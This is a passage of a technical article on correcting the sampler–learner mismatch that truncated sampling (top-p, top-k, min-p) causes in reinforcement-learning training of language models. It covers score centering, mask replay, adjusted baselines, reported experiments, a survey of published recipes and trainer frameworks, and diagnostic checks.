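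If the nucleus is larger than the head, the approximation assigns some of the sampler's probability to tokens that the sampler can't produce. Suppose the engine logs only A and B. Their truncated probabilities sum to 0.870, and C has the remaining 0.130. The approximation spreads that 0.130 over C, D and E in proportion to their policy probabilities, which gives 0.078, 0.033 and 0.020. With a constant advantage of 1, C's logit rises by 0.052 per draw on average, and the logits of D and E fall by 0.033 and 0.020. About two thirds of the original drift remains. With 128 logged tokens, the nucleus can't be larger than the head under top-k 20, and it should rarely be larger under top-p on mathematics, where nuclei are small.

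Subtracting the drift requires the inference engine to log token probabilities after truncation. If it logs probabilities from the full softmax, as vLLM does by default, the calculated drift is zero whenever the sampler and policy have the same weights, so the correction does not remove the drift caused by truncation.

Score centering can be combined with importance ratios by subtracting the expected weighted score, $\sum_v \mu_v w_v\nabla\log\pi_v$, where $w_v$ is the weight on token $v$. For exact, uncapped ratios, the approximate formula always gives zero, which is correct if the sampler has full support but wrong under truncation. In the five-token example, the code assigns the missing tail a probability close to zero and a ratio of 80,000. Their product cancels the correction, so 92% of the drift remains. Capping the ratio at 2, as truncated importance sampling does, avoids the problem.

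### Why it equals renormalising over the kept set

For a truncated sampler, the expected score is $\nabla\log\pi(S)$, as derived earlier. The centred score of a kept token is therefore

$$\nabla\log\pi_y - \nabla\log\pi(S) = \nabla\log\frac{\pi_y}{\pi(S)}$$

The fraction on the right is the token's probability after renormalising over the kept set. Its gradient is the score that mask replay uses, so the two methods make the same update for every sampled token, not just on average. Wang and colleagues give this proof and also checked it in code by running both methods on four sequences of 300 tokens, with kept sets of 1 to 19 tokens. The gradients differed only by rounding error, about three parts in a million.

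Score centering therefore has the same limits as mask replay when truncation is the only mismatch, and the choice between them is an engineering one. Mask replay needs the identities of the kept tokens, while centering also needs their probabilities. In the training framework verl, centering over the kept set is optional and off by default.

### Where they differ when weights are stale or quantised

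*Score centering and mask replay* stop being interchangeable when the sampler's logits differ from the learner's. Quantisation, which stores numbers at reduced precision to speed up generation, has this effect, and so do stale weights. *Sampler Replay* proves that full-vocabulary score centering is the same as putting the sampler's logits into the learner's forward pass. The logit update for a sampled token is

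$$A\,(e_y - \mu)$$

where $e_y$ is one for the sampled token and zero elsewhere. Mask replay gives $A\,(e_y - \pi_S)$, where $\pi_S$ is the learner's current policy, renormalised over the stored set.

In the earlier example, the five-token policy flattens after the engine has drawn its samples. Over the stored set A, B and C, the learner's probabilities become 0.535, 0.326 and 0.140, compared with the sampler's 0.543, 0.326 and 0.130. With a constant advantage of 1, mask replay without importance ratios raises A's logit by 0.009 and lowers C's by the same amount, a small drift towards the older policy. Score centering and mask replay with exact ratios both produce no drift.

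The centred update has a different weakness because, by the same formula, it doesn't depend on the learner's current probabilities. If only A earns a reward, the expected change in A's logit is +0.248, whether the learner now gives A a probability of 0.5 or 0.99. With mask replay and exact ratios, the change would shrink to about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, because there is little left to learn. The centred update stays the same size until the sampler receives new weights, so a long delay can move the policy far beyond what the data support.

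Centering also leaves two effects of staleness uncorrected, according to *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The older policy still generates the prefixes, and it also generates the continuations that determine whether a token looks good. A token that led to failure when the older policy finished the response might lead to success under the current one. The paper adds a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$ at each prefix, which discourages the learner from moving far from the sampler between weight updates. Combined with capped importance ratios, this penalty gave the best final scores on all six of the paper's agentic tasks, including a 14.3% improvement over score centering on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in simulated apps.

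That penalty is finite only if the sampler gives some probability to every token the policy can produce. Truncation makes it infinite, so a team that truncates would have to compute the penalty over only the kept tokens or stop truncating.

### Experiments from 0.6B to 30B

Marek and Ryabinin tested weight noise, quantisation and staleness, but not top-p. The evidence that centering works under truncation is therefore its equivalence to renormalisation and the renormalised runs at 2B and 9B.

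The comparison used the same training rule for every correction, with group-centred rewards and a single plain gradient step per batch. The smaller experiments trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown with three seeds. With fixed noise added to the sampler's weights, only score centering stayed stable at the highest noise level, either alone or combined with capped or masked ratios. It also did best with an 8-bit sampler. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering did worse alone than combined with ratios, as expected, since it ignores how far the learner has moved.

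The larger experiments trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens. With the 4-bit attention cache that made uncorrected training collapse, score centering reached 52% training accuracy, averaged over five seeds, and truncated importance sampling reached 51% over four. With a coarser integer format, score centering reached 30% over four seeds and truncated importance sampling 12% over three, while every other method ended below 5%. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch deliberately severe because a mild one doesn't separate the methods within a few hundred steps.

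*Sampler Replay* reports less favourable results for score centering, also with three seeds per method:

- On Qwen3-0.6B-Base with a 4-bit attention cache, centering learned at first and then collapsed, with or without capped ratios.
- On Sokoban puzzles with a 4-billion-parameter model, centering reached 45.6% at step 600. A version that also replayed the sampler's hidden states and gave less weight to badly mismatched tokens reached 55.9%.
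- On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, centering reached the same peak as that version and got there sooner, but centering with capped ratios didn't improve at all.

The last result is hard to reconcile with Marek and Ryabinin's recommendation to add ratios. But their advice was for stale weights, and these runs used fresh weights with a quantised sampler. Capped ratios may help when the mismatch comes from stale weights but hurt when it comes from quantisation.

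The collapses with a quantised sampler are probably weak evidence about top-p, because quantisation changes the calculation in every layer of the network, while centering corrects only the final probabilities. Truncation acts after the last layer. If the sampler and the trainer use the same weights and arithmetic, their hidden states also match, and only the final probabilities need correcting.

Lambert writes that many leading labs have quietly reported using score centering. This suggests that the method is practical at scale, but without published runs, these reports don't establish how much it helps.

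### What the baseline does after centering

Once the scores are centred, the baseline again affects only the noise in the update, as it does under exact sampling. Han and Hu compare the choices. The group mean is estimated from the sampled rewards and needs at least two responses per prompt. With centred scores, a constant baseline is also unbiased and works with a single response. It gives less noise than the group mean only if it is close enough to the best value,

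$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|D\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|D\|^2}$$

where $D$ is the sum of the centred scores over the response. This is an average reward in which responses with larger gradients count more. Longer responses tend to have larger gradients, so $b^*$ lies above the mean reward if longer responses tend to be correct and below it if they tend to fail. It also differs between prompts, so no single constant is best for a whole batch.

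Without centering, a baseline that weights responses by length has a second use. It changes the drift.

### Three ways to change only the advantages

Wang and colleagues consider three corrections for trainers that let users set the advantages but not the scores. The forms below are for a loss that weights all tokens equally, where $L_i$ is the length of response $i$, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar\delta_i$ is its mean sharpness gap.

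The *length-weighted baseline*, which the "adjusted" 2B runs used, comes from OPO, a 2025 method by Hao and colleagues. It sets the net advantage of every group to zero:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i L_i r_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

The *gap-weighted baseline* also accounts for the size of the gap in each response, and so for the gap covariance:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i L_i\bar\delta_i r_i}{\sum_i L_i\bar\delta_i}$$

It makes $\sum_i L_i\bar\delta_i A_i$ zero in every group. That sum is the drift's first-order effect on entropy, up to sign and step size. The net advantage is then usually nonzero, because it has to offset the gap covariance.

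The *per-batch shift* starts from ordinary group-mean advantages and adds one constant to all of them:

$$c = -\frac{\sum_i L_i\bar\delta_i A_i}{\sum_i L_i\bar\delta_i}$$

The sums run over the whole batch, and the trainer recalculates $c$ before every update. The total effect on entropy is zero, but individual groups can gain or lose entropy. For example, a group of eight correct responses has advantages of zero under the gap-weighted baseline, but under the per-batch shift all eight advantages equal $c$, unless the trainer drops such groups.

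### One group by hand

The earlier group has four responses with lengths of 500, 700, 800 and 2,000 tokens, and only the first two are correct. If the mean gap is 0.004 on the correct responses and 0.006 on the incorrect ones, the products $L_i\bar\delta_i$ are 2.0, 2.8, 4.8 and 12.0, which sum to 21.6.

The length-weighted baseline is 1,200/4,000 = 0.30. The gap-weighted baseline is 4.8/21.6 = 0.222. The last column shows $-\sum_i L_i\bar\delta_i A_i$, which is positive if the drift raises entropy.

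| Baseline | Value | Advantage, correct | Advantage, incorrect | Net advantage | Entropy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.500 | +0.500 | −0.500 | −0.200 | +6.00 |
| Length-weighted | 0.300 | +0.700 | −0.300 | 0 | +1.68 |
| Gap-weighted | 0.222 | +0.778 | −0.222 | +0.078 | 0 |

The length-weighted baseline removes 72% of the entropy effect here, and the other 28% is the gap covariance. If this group were the whole batch, the per-batch shift would be 6.00/21.6 = +0.278. Adding it to the group-mean advantages gives +0.778 and −0.222, the same advantages as the gap-weighted baseline gives.

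### Ten steps at 9B

Wang and colleagues report that ten steps with the length-weighted baseline raised the 9-billion-parameter model's held-out accuracy to 83.5%, compared with 75.3% for the group mean. The 8.2-point gain (95% interval 4.2 to 12.1) appeared in all four seeds. Accuracy also rose on the four public benchmarks, with gains ranging from 7.5 points on MATH-500 to 15.8 on AMC 2023. Entropy increased by 0.016 nats, compared with 0.215 for the group mean.

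In the control runs, which used exact sampling, switching to the length-weighted baseline raised held-out accuracy by only 0.2 points. The benefit under nucleus sampling therefore depends on the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the policy, and noise reduction probably doesn't explain it. As in the other 9B comparisons, part of the gain may be recovery from earlier drift.

Ten steps are too few to test whether the remaining gap covariance causes trouble. At 2B, the length-weighted baseline only delayed the explosion in entropy.

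### A hundred steps at 2B

The table adds the other corrections to the earlier 100-step runs. The truncated sampler is the same, and over-length responses still count as failures. Its first and last rows repeat earlier results for comparison. The fixed shifts add the same constant at every step.

| Correction | Seeds | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-weighted baseline | 3 | 4.5–6.5 | 22.2% |
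| Length-weighted, plus fixed shift of 0.05 | 2 | 0.40 and 0.87 | 64.0% and 33.3% |
| Gap-weighted baseline | 3 | 0.20–0.29 | 68.7% |
| Per-batch shift | 3 | 0.14–0.20 | 70.4% |
| Group mean, plus fixed shift of 0.13 | 2 | 0.15 and 0.27 | 69.2% |
| Renormalised learner | 2 | 0.21 and 0.26 | 69.2% |

The gap-weighted baseline and the per-batch shift did about as well as renormalising. With two or three seeds and 300 test problems, the differences between the last four rows are too small to rank them. When the runs began with an artificially flattened policy, the gap-weighted baseline also brought entropy back down, from 0.40 to 0.35 and 0.32 nats in 50 steps.

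The run with a fixed shift of 0.05 shows why timing matters. The shift equals the average net advantage that the gap-weighted baseline produced over its own 100 steps. At first this was more than enough, and entropy fell to about 0.2 nats by steps 40 to 45. Then the gap covariance outgrew the shift, and entropy began to rise. In one seed, the covariance went from a quarter of the size of the compensating term to 7.6 times as large. The two adaptive methods measure the gaps again at every step, so their compensation grows whenever the covariance does.

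A fixed shift of 0.13 worked for 100 steps, but the right value has to be found first. Wang and colleagues chose 0.13 to match the average per-batch shift from completed runs. It also helped that over-length failures became rarer during training and the net advantage rose on its own. The same shift could still become too small in a longer run.

### Stable entropy with biased updates

These baselines balance increases in entropy at some prefixes against decreases at others. The policy still drifts at both. In the earlier example with first tokens X and Y, only correct responses followed X and only incorrect ones followed Y, and the correct update for token D was zero after either one. With the advantages from the group above, the expected change in D's logit is:

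| Method | Correct responses' prefix | Incorrect responses' prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| Length-weighted baseline | −0.035 | +0.015 |
| Gap-weighted baseline | −0.039 | +0.011 |
| Score centering | 0 | 0 |

The gap-weighted baseline reduces the push after incorrect prefixes by strengthening the pull after correct ones. As a result, D's probability at promising prefixes falls even faster, although no response has provided evidence that D is a bad choice. The 100-step runs show no loss of accuracy from this faster decline, but a method that tracks only total entropy wouldn't detect the decline.

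The cancellation is only approximate in a network trained with Adam, but it was close enough in the 2B runs. With the gap-weighted baseline, entropy fell by 0.0015 nats per step over the first 15 steps, close to the rate of about 0.001 under exact sampling.

Calculating the gaps takes the same full set of logits as renormalising, so a team that can calculate them can usually renormalise instead, and Wang and colleagues recommend correcting the learner where possible. They also tested a substitute that needs no kept sets, replacing each response's gap with its average negative log-probability, which the engine already logs before truncation. On batches from the 15-step runs, this removed 96–99% of the gap covariance that the length-weighted baseline leaves. In three 100-step runs, entropy ended between 0.18 and 0.41 nats and accuracy averaged 67.4%. When a trainer's loss function can't be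 changed, this substitute is the least demanding correction that has evidence to support it.

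## Should training text be sampled with truncation at all?

A team can avoid the off-policy problem by sampling at temperature one without truncation, and the controlled experiments on mathematics give little reason not to. The best arguments for truncation come from developers who train very large models on very long responses, but these arguments are based on what the developers observed during training, not on controlled comparisons.

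### The case for truncation

DeepSeek-AI argues in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that extremely improbable tokens make bad optimisation targets, and the size of the score shows why. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 and a hundred other tokens have 0.0001 each. With an advantage of 1, drawing the top token raises its logit by 0.01. Drawing a rare token raises its logit by almost 1 and lowers the top token's by 0.99. As a vector, the second update is 140 times as long as the first. The rare tokens make up 1% of draws but account for 99.5% of the average squared length of the updates.

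Much of the update from rare tokens may be noise. A correct answer can contain a typo, and the update then reinforces the typo far more strongly than the ordinary tokens around it. These errors average out over many samples, but a training step contains few samples at any one prefix. Where the top token has at least 97% of the probability, top-p sampling at 0.97 would keep only that token and remove the noise.

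A rare token can also disrupt the text that follows it. Microsoft AI observed that as responses grew longer during reinforcement learning, its models began putting foreign-language tokens into their reasoning. The mixed-language responses coincided with spikes in the gap between the engine's and the learner's log-probabilities, and training eventually became unstable.

Microsoft AI responded with a reward for staying in English. The reward starts at 1, loses 0.005 for every non-English word and has a weight of 0.5 in the total. One stray word lowers a response's total reward by only 0.0025, and the penalty applies to all the response's tokens, not just the stray one. Top-p acts directly on the token, and Microsoft AI found it "similarly effective" at preventing single, improbable foreign tokens.

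Top-p with mask replay keeps a stray foreign word out of the training text, but it doesn't teach the policy to avoid that word, because the language reward can't penalise a word that never appears. Once a response has switched languages, more foreign words become probable and enter the nucleus, so top-p no longer excludes them and only the reward discourages them.

DeepSeek-AI likewise found that top-p with mask replay preserved language consistency. But both developers also used a language-consistency reward, and neither gives figures that separate the two effects. Their reports show that truncation works in a large system, but not how much it helps.

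### The case for exact sampling

Exact sampling needs no stored masks or special loss, and it can draw any token. The draws that cause most of the noise also provide the only evidence about alternatives to the top token.

That noise did no visible harm in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where exact sampling matched renormalised training on held-out problems with both the 2B and 9B models. On a separate set of 32 problems, each attempted eight times, the 9B model scored 83.3% after exact sampling and 81.3% after renormalised training. This gap is too small to mean much, since another comparison on the same set had a 95% interval almost 14 points wide.

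These evaluations also weaken the argument for truncation that a model should train with the sampler it will use once deployed. All the 9B tests used the truncated sampler, yet the models trained on exact samples did just as well as those trained for that sampler.

Yang and colleagues disabled truncation in *Stale but Stable* to keep full support, which they describe as simpler than replaying masks. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on responses of up to 32,000 tokens, and the best of their 13 methods raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 9.4% to 35.8%. (The main text gives the sampling temperature as 0.95 and the appendices as 1.0, but the sampler has full support either way.) They ran each configuration with one seed and never used top-p, so the experiment shows that a 30B model can learn from untruncated text, but not whether truncation would have helped.

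It also shows that full support doesn't protect a run from other kinds of mismatch. When the engine received new weights only every eight steps, two of the 13 methods collapsed at around step 425. Both were standard algorithms with no extra stabiliser.

The comparison at 9B doesn't settle whether truncation is needed to limit foreign-language words, because it lasted ten steps and capped responses at 8,192 tokens. Microsoft AI saw the problem emerge as responses grew longer, and it eventually allowed responses of up to 128,000 tokens. A sensible approach is to start with exact sampling, count foreign-language words as responses lengthen, and add truncation with a replayed mask only if a language reward doesn't keep the count down.

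### Choosing a threshold

A team that truncates has to weigh exploration against the cost of transferring masks, as Microsoft AI did when it chose $p = 0.97$.

The benefit of a higher threshold depends on the prefix. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.96, a plausible alternative has 0.02, and thousands of unsuitable tokens share the last 0.02. At $p = 0.95$, nucleus sampling keeps only the top token. At 0.97 it also keeps the alternative, so the model can learn whether that token leads to better answers. Raising the threshold to 0.99 adds only unsuitable tokens. But if the top token had a probability of 0.975, a threshold of 0.97 would exclude the alternative.

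Group size also matters, because a wider nucleus is more useful to a team that samples many responses per prompt. With $p = 0.97$, the engine draws the alternative about 2% of the time. If all the responses in a group pass through this prefix, the probability that at least one includes the alternative is 15% for a group of eight and 93% for a group of 128, the size Microsoft AI uses.

This trade-off assumes that the learner corrects for the truncation. Without that correction, the threshold also determines the size of the drift, which was still measurable at $p = 0.99$ in the 2B experiments.

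### What published recipes use

Wang and colleagues collected 123 technical reports, papers and public recipes that describe this kind of training, and classified each by the sampler that produced its training text. They had sought out 18 of them because their frameworks truncate by default, so they left those out when estimating how common each practice is. The other 105 divide as follows:

| Sampler for training text | Entries |
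|---|---|
| No truncation, and the learner applies the temperature | 46 |
| Truncation, with a correction in the learner | 2 |
| Truncation, uncorrected | 5 |
| Temperature that the learner doesn't apply | 2 |
| Not disclosed | 50 |

Of the 55 entries that disclose their sampler, seven (13%) trained with an uncorrected mismatch. This count does not treat importance ratios as a correction. Another 46 avoided the mismatch by not truncating and by matching the temperature. Few entries truncated and then corrected for it.

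The sampler is undisclosed for 50 of the 105 entries, so the overall mismatch rate could be anywhere from 7%, if none of those 50 had a mismatch, to 54%, if all of them did. Most reports on large models are in the undisclosed group, so Wang and colleagues say that their 13% describes public recipes, not production systems. Their count of two corrected entries seems low, because they name four systems that replay masks, from DeepSeek-AI, Microsoft AI, Xiaomi and Cognition.

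A model's public page may recommend sampling settings such as top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. These are usually meant for evaluating or using the finished model, so they can't be assumed to be the settings used in training. Wang and colleagues did not count them as training settings.

### How mismatch enters unnoticed

A framework's defaults can introduce a mismatch that no one chose. ROLL's default temperature of 0.95 and top-p of 0.7 would keep only A and B in the five-token example, with probabilities of 0.63 and 0.37. They would discard 0.20 of the probability mass, compared with 0.08 at top-p 0.9, and the sharpness gap would be about three times as large.

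Sampling settings can also come from the model, as Megatron-LM's top-k limit appears to. Swapping in another model could therefore change the training sampler without any change to the training script. A setting meant for users of the finished model can also end up controlling how training text is sampled for its successor.

Truncation can also come from older software. Recipes from TRL versions 0.16 and 0.17, EasyR1 version 0.3 and Unsloth's GRPO notebooks used top-k 50, top-p 0.99 or min-p 0.1. A team that copied one may still be truncating, even if the current version of the framework doesn't.

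### Framework support in October 2026

Wang and colleagues surveyed the code of 19 trainers for their October 2026 preprint, and the table groups the trainers by how that code handled truncation. Several had added their corrections only that year, so the table may soon be out of date.

| Treatment of truncation | Trainers |
|---|---|
| Replays the mask automatically | TRL's AsyncGRPOTrainer, slime, prime-rl |
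| Can replay the mask, off by default | SkyRL |
| Recomputes the kept set automatically | NeMo-RL |
| Can recompute the kept set, off by default | Unsloth |
| Can centre the score over the kept set, off by default | verl |
| Rejects top-p below one | torchtitan |
| No correction | OpenRLHF, TRL's GRPOTrainer, open-instruct, AReaL, tinker-cookbook, rLLM, Megatron-LM, ROLL, torchforge, OpenPipe ART, Atropos |

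Libraries that correct for truncation automatically may not cover every case. Slime replays the mask for top-p only, so a user who adds a top-k limit can't assume that the learner corrects for it. Prime-rl doesn't allow min-p. NeMo-RL's correction doesn't cover min-p, and NVIDIA's documentation lists only top-k and top-p as inputs to the filter. TRL has two trainers with similar names, and only the asynchronous one replays the mask.

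Torchtitan's restriction seems to be temporary. It applies "until the trainer replays truncated sampling", according to the title of the change that introduced it, which was merged on 4 October 2026.

Of the 11 trainers without a correction, the first six in that row sample without truncation by default, so they are safe until a user changes the setting. Of the other five, ROLL truncates by default, while Megatron-LM, torchforge, OpenPipe ART and Atropos leave at least part of the sampling configuration to the engine, the model's settings, the user or the training environment. None of these five applies the sampling temperature in its learner, so changing the temperature also causes a mismatch.

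### Checking the settings and the logs

A check should start with the temperature, top-p, top-k and min-p values that the engine receives, because other software may fill in values that the training script omits. If the temperature isn't 1, the learner must divide its logits by that temperature. If any truncation is active, the learner needs one of the corrections in the table.

The next step is to find out whether the engine logged its log-probabilities before or after truncation. In vLLM's *topk topp sampler*, a setting determines this. Sampling a few responses with top-k set to 1 shows which kind an engine returns. Only one token survives at each position, so its probability after truncation is one and its log-probability is zero. If the log contains clearly negative values, the engine recorded them before truncation.

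This test is worth repeating after every software upgrade. In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a user reported worse reward curves after upgrading vLLM in prime-rl. A reply suggested that the new version had probably begun to return log-probabilities computed after temperature and truncation. The thread is weak evidence for that cause, but it shows how an upgrade could change what a logged number means without changing its name.

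### Measuring the kept mass

The team can then generate a batch with the current weights and, before any update, divide the learner's probability for each sampled token by the engine's. Li's correction module in verl has a preset that reports such statistics without altering the training, provided that the engine's log-probabilities are switched on. Apart from rounding differences, the ratios have these patterns:

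| Situation | Average ratio | Individual ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler and learner agree | 1 | All 1 |
| Uncorrected truncation | Below 1 | None above 1 |
| Temperature that the learner doesn't apply | 1 | Some above 1, some below |
| Engine logged values before temperature and truncation | 1 | All 1 |

With uncorrected truncation at temperature one, each ratio equals the total probability of the tokens kept at that position. The last row looks the same as the first, so the team needs to start by testing the logs.

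The learner can also check for truncation without the engine's log-probabilities. It applies a rule such as top-k 20 and top-p 0.95 to its own logits and counts how many sampled tokens fall outside the resulting set. If the set holds 99% of the probability on average, sampling without truncation should put about 1,000 of every 100,000 tokens outside it. In the truncated 2B runs, numerical differences alone put about 60 outside. A count near zero when about 1,000 are expected is strong evidence that the engine is truncating.

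### Watching the drift during training

Wang and colleagues recommend logging the net advantage and the average sharpness gap. The net advantage must use each token's weight in the loss after any masking of over-length responses. Under top-p, top-k or min-p sampling, a negative net advantage means that its contribution to the drift raises entropy.

A nonzero net advantage is harmless to entropy if the sampler and learner use the same distribution. At 9B, the net advantage averaged −0.090 under exact sampling, where entropy barely changed, and −0.070 under uncorrected truncation, where entropy rose sharply. The sharpness gap distinguishes the two cases. Its trend can also serve as a warning, because in the 2B runs that collapsed, the gap rose before entropy approached its peak.

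The average negative log-probability, which replaced the gap in the adjusted baseline that needs the least compute, also helps identify responses with large gaps. In the 15-step truncated runs, its correlation with the gap was 0.97–0.98 across all responses and 0.91–0.93 within groups. It can't show whether a mismatch exists, because it is nonzero under exact sampling too.

Entropy is easiest to interpret when the team measures it on a fixed set of responses, so that changes in the text don't affect the result. Even then, a flat entropy curve isn't proof that the drift is gone. Microsoft AI's system, for example, adjusts PPO's upper clipping limit after every step to keep entropy near 0.3 nats. Such a controller could offset the drift's effect on entropy while the policy still drifts at individual prefixes.

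The most direct test for a mismatch between the sampler and the learner is to repeat the 2B experiment that trained one copy of the model with every advantage set to +1 and another with every advantage at −1. If entropy moves clearly in opposite directions in the two copies, there is a mismatch. Over-length responses should stay in the loss during this test, because masking them can move the policy even without a mismatch.
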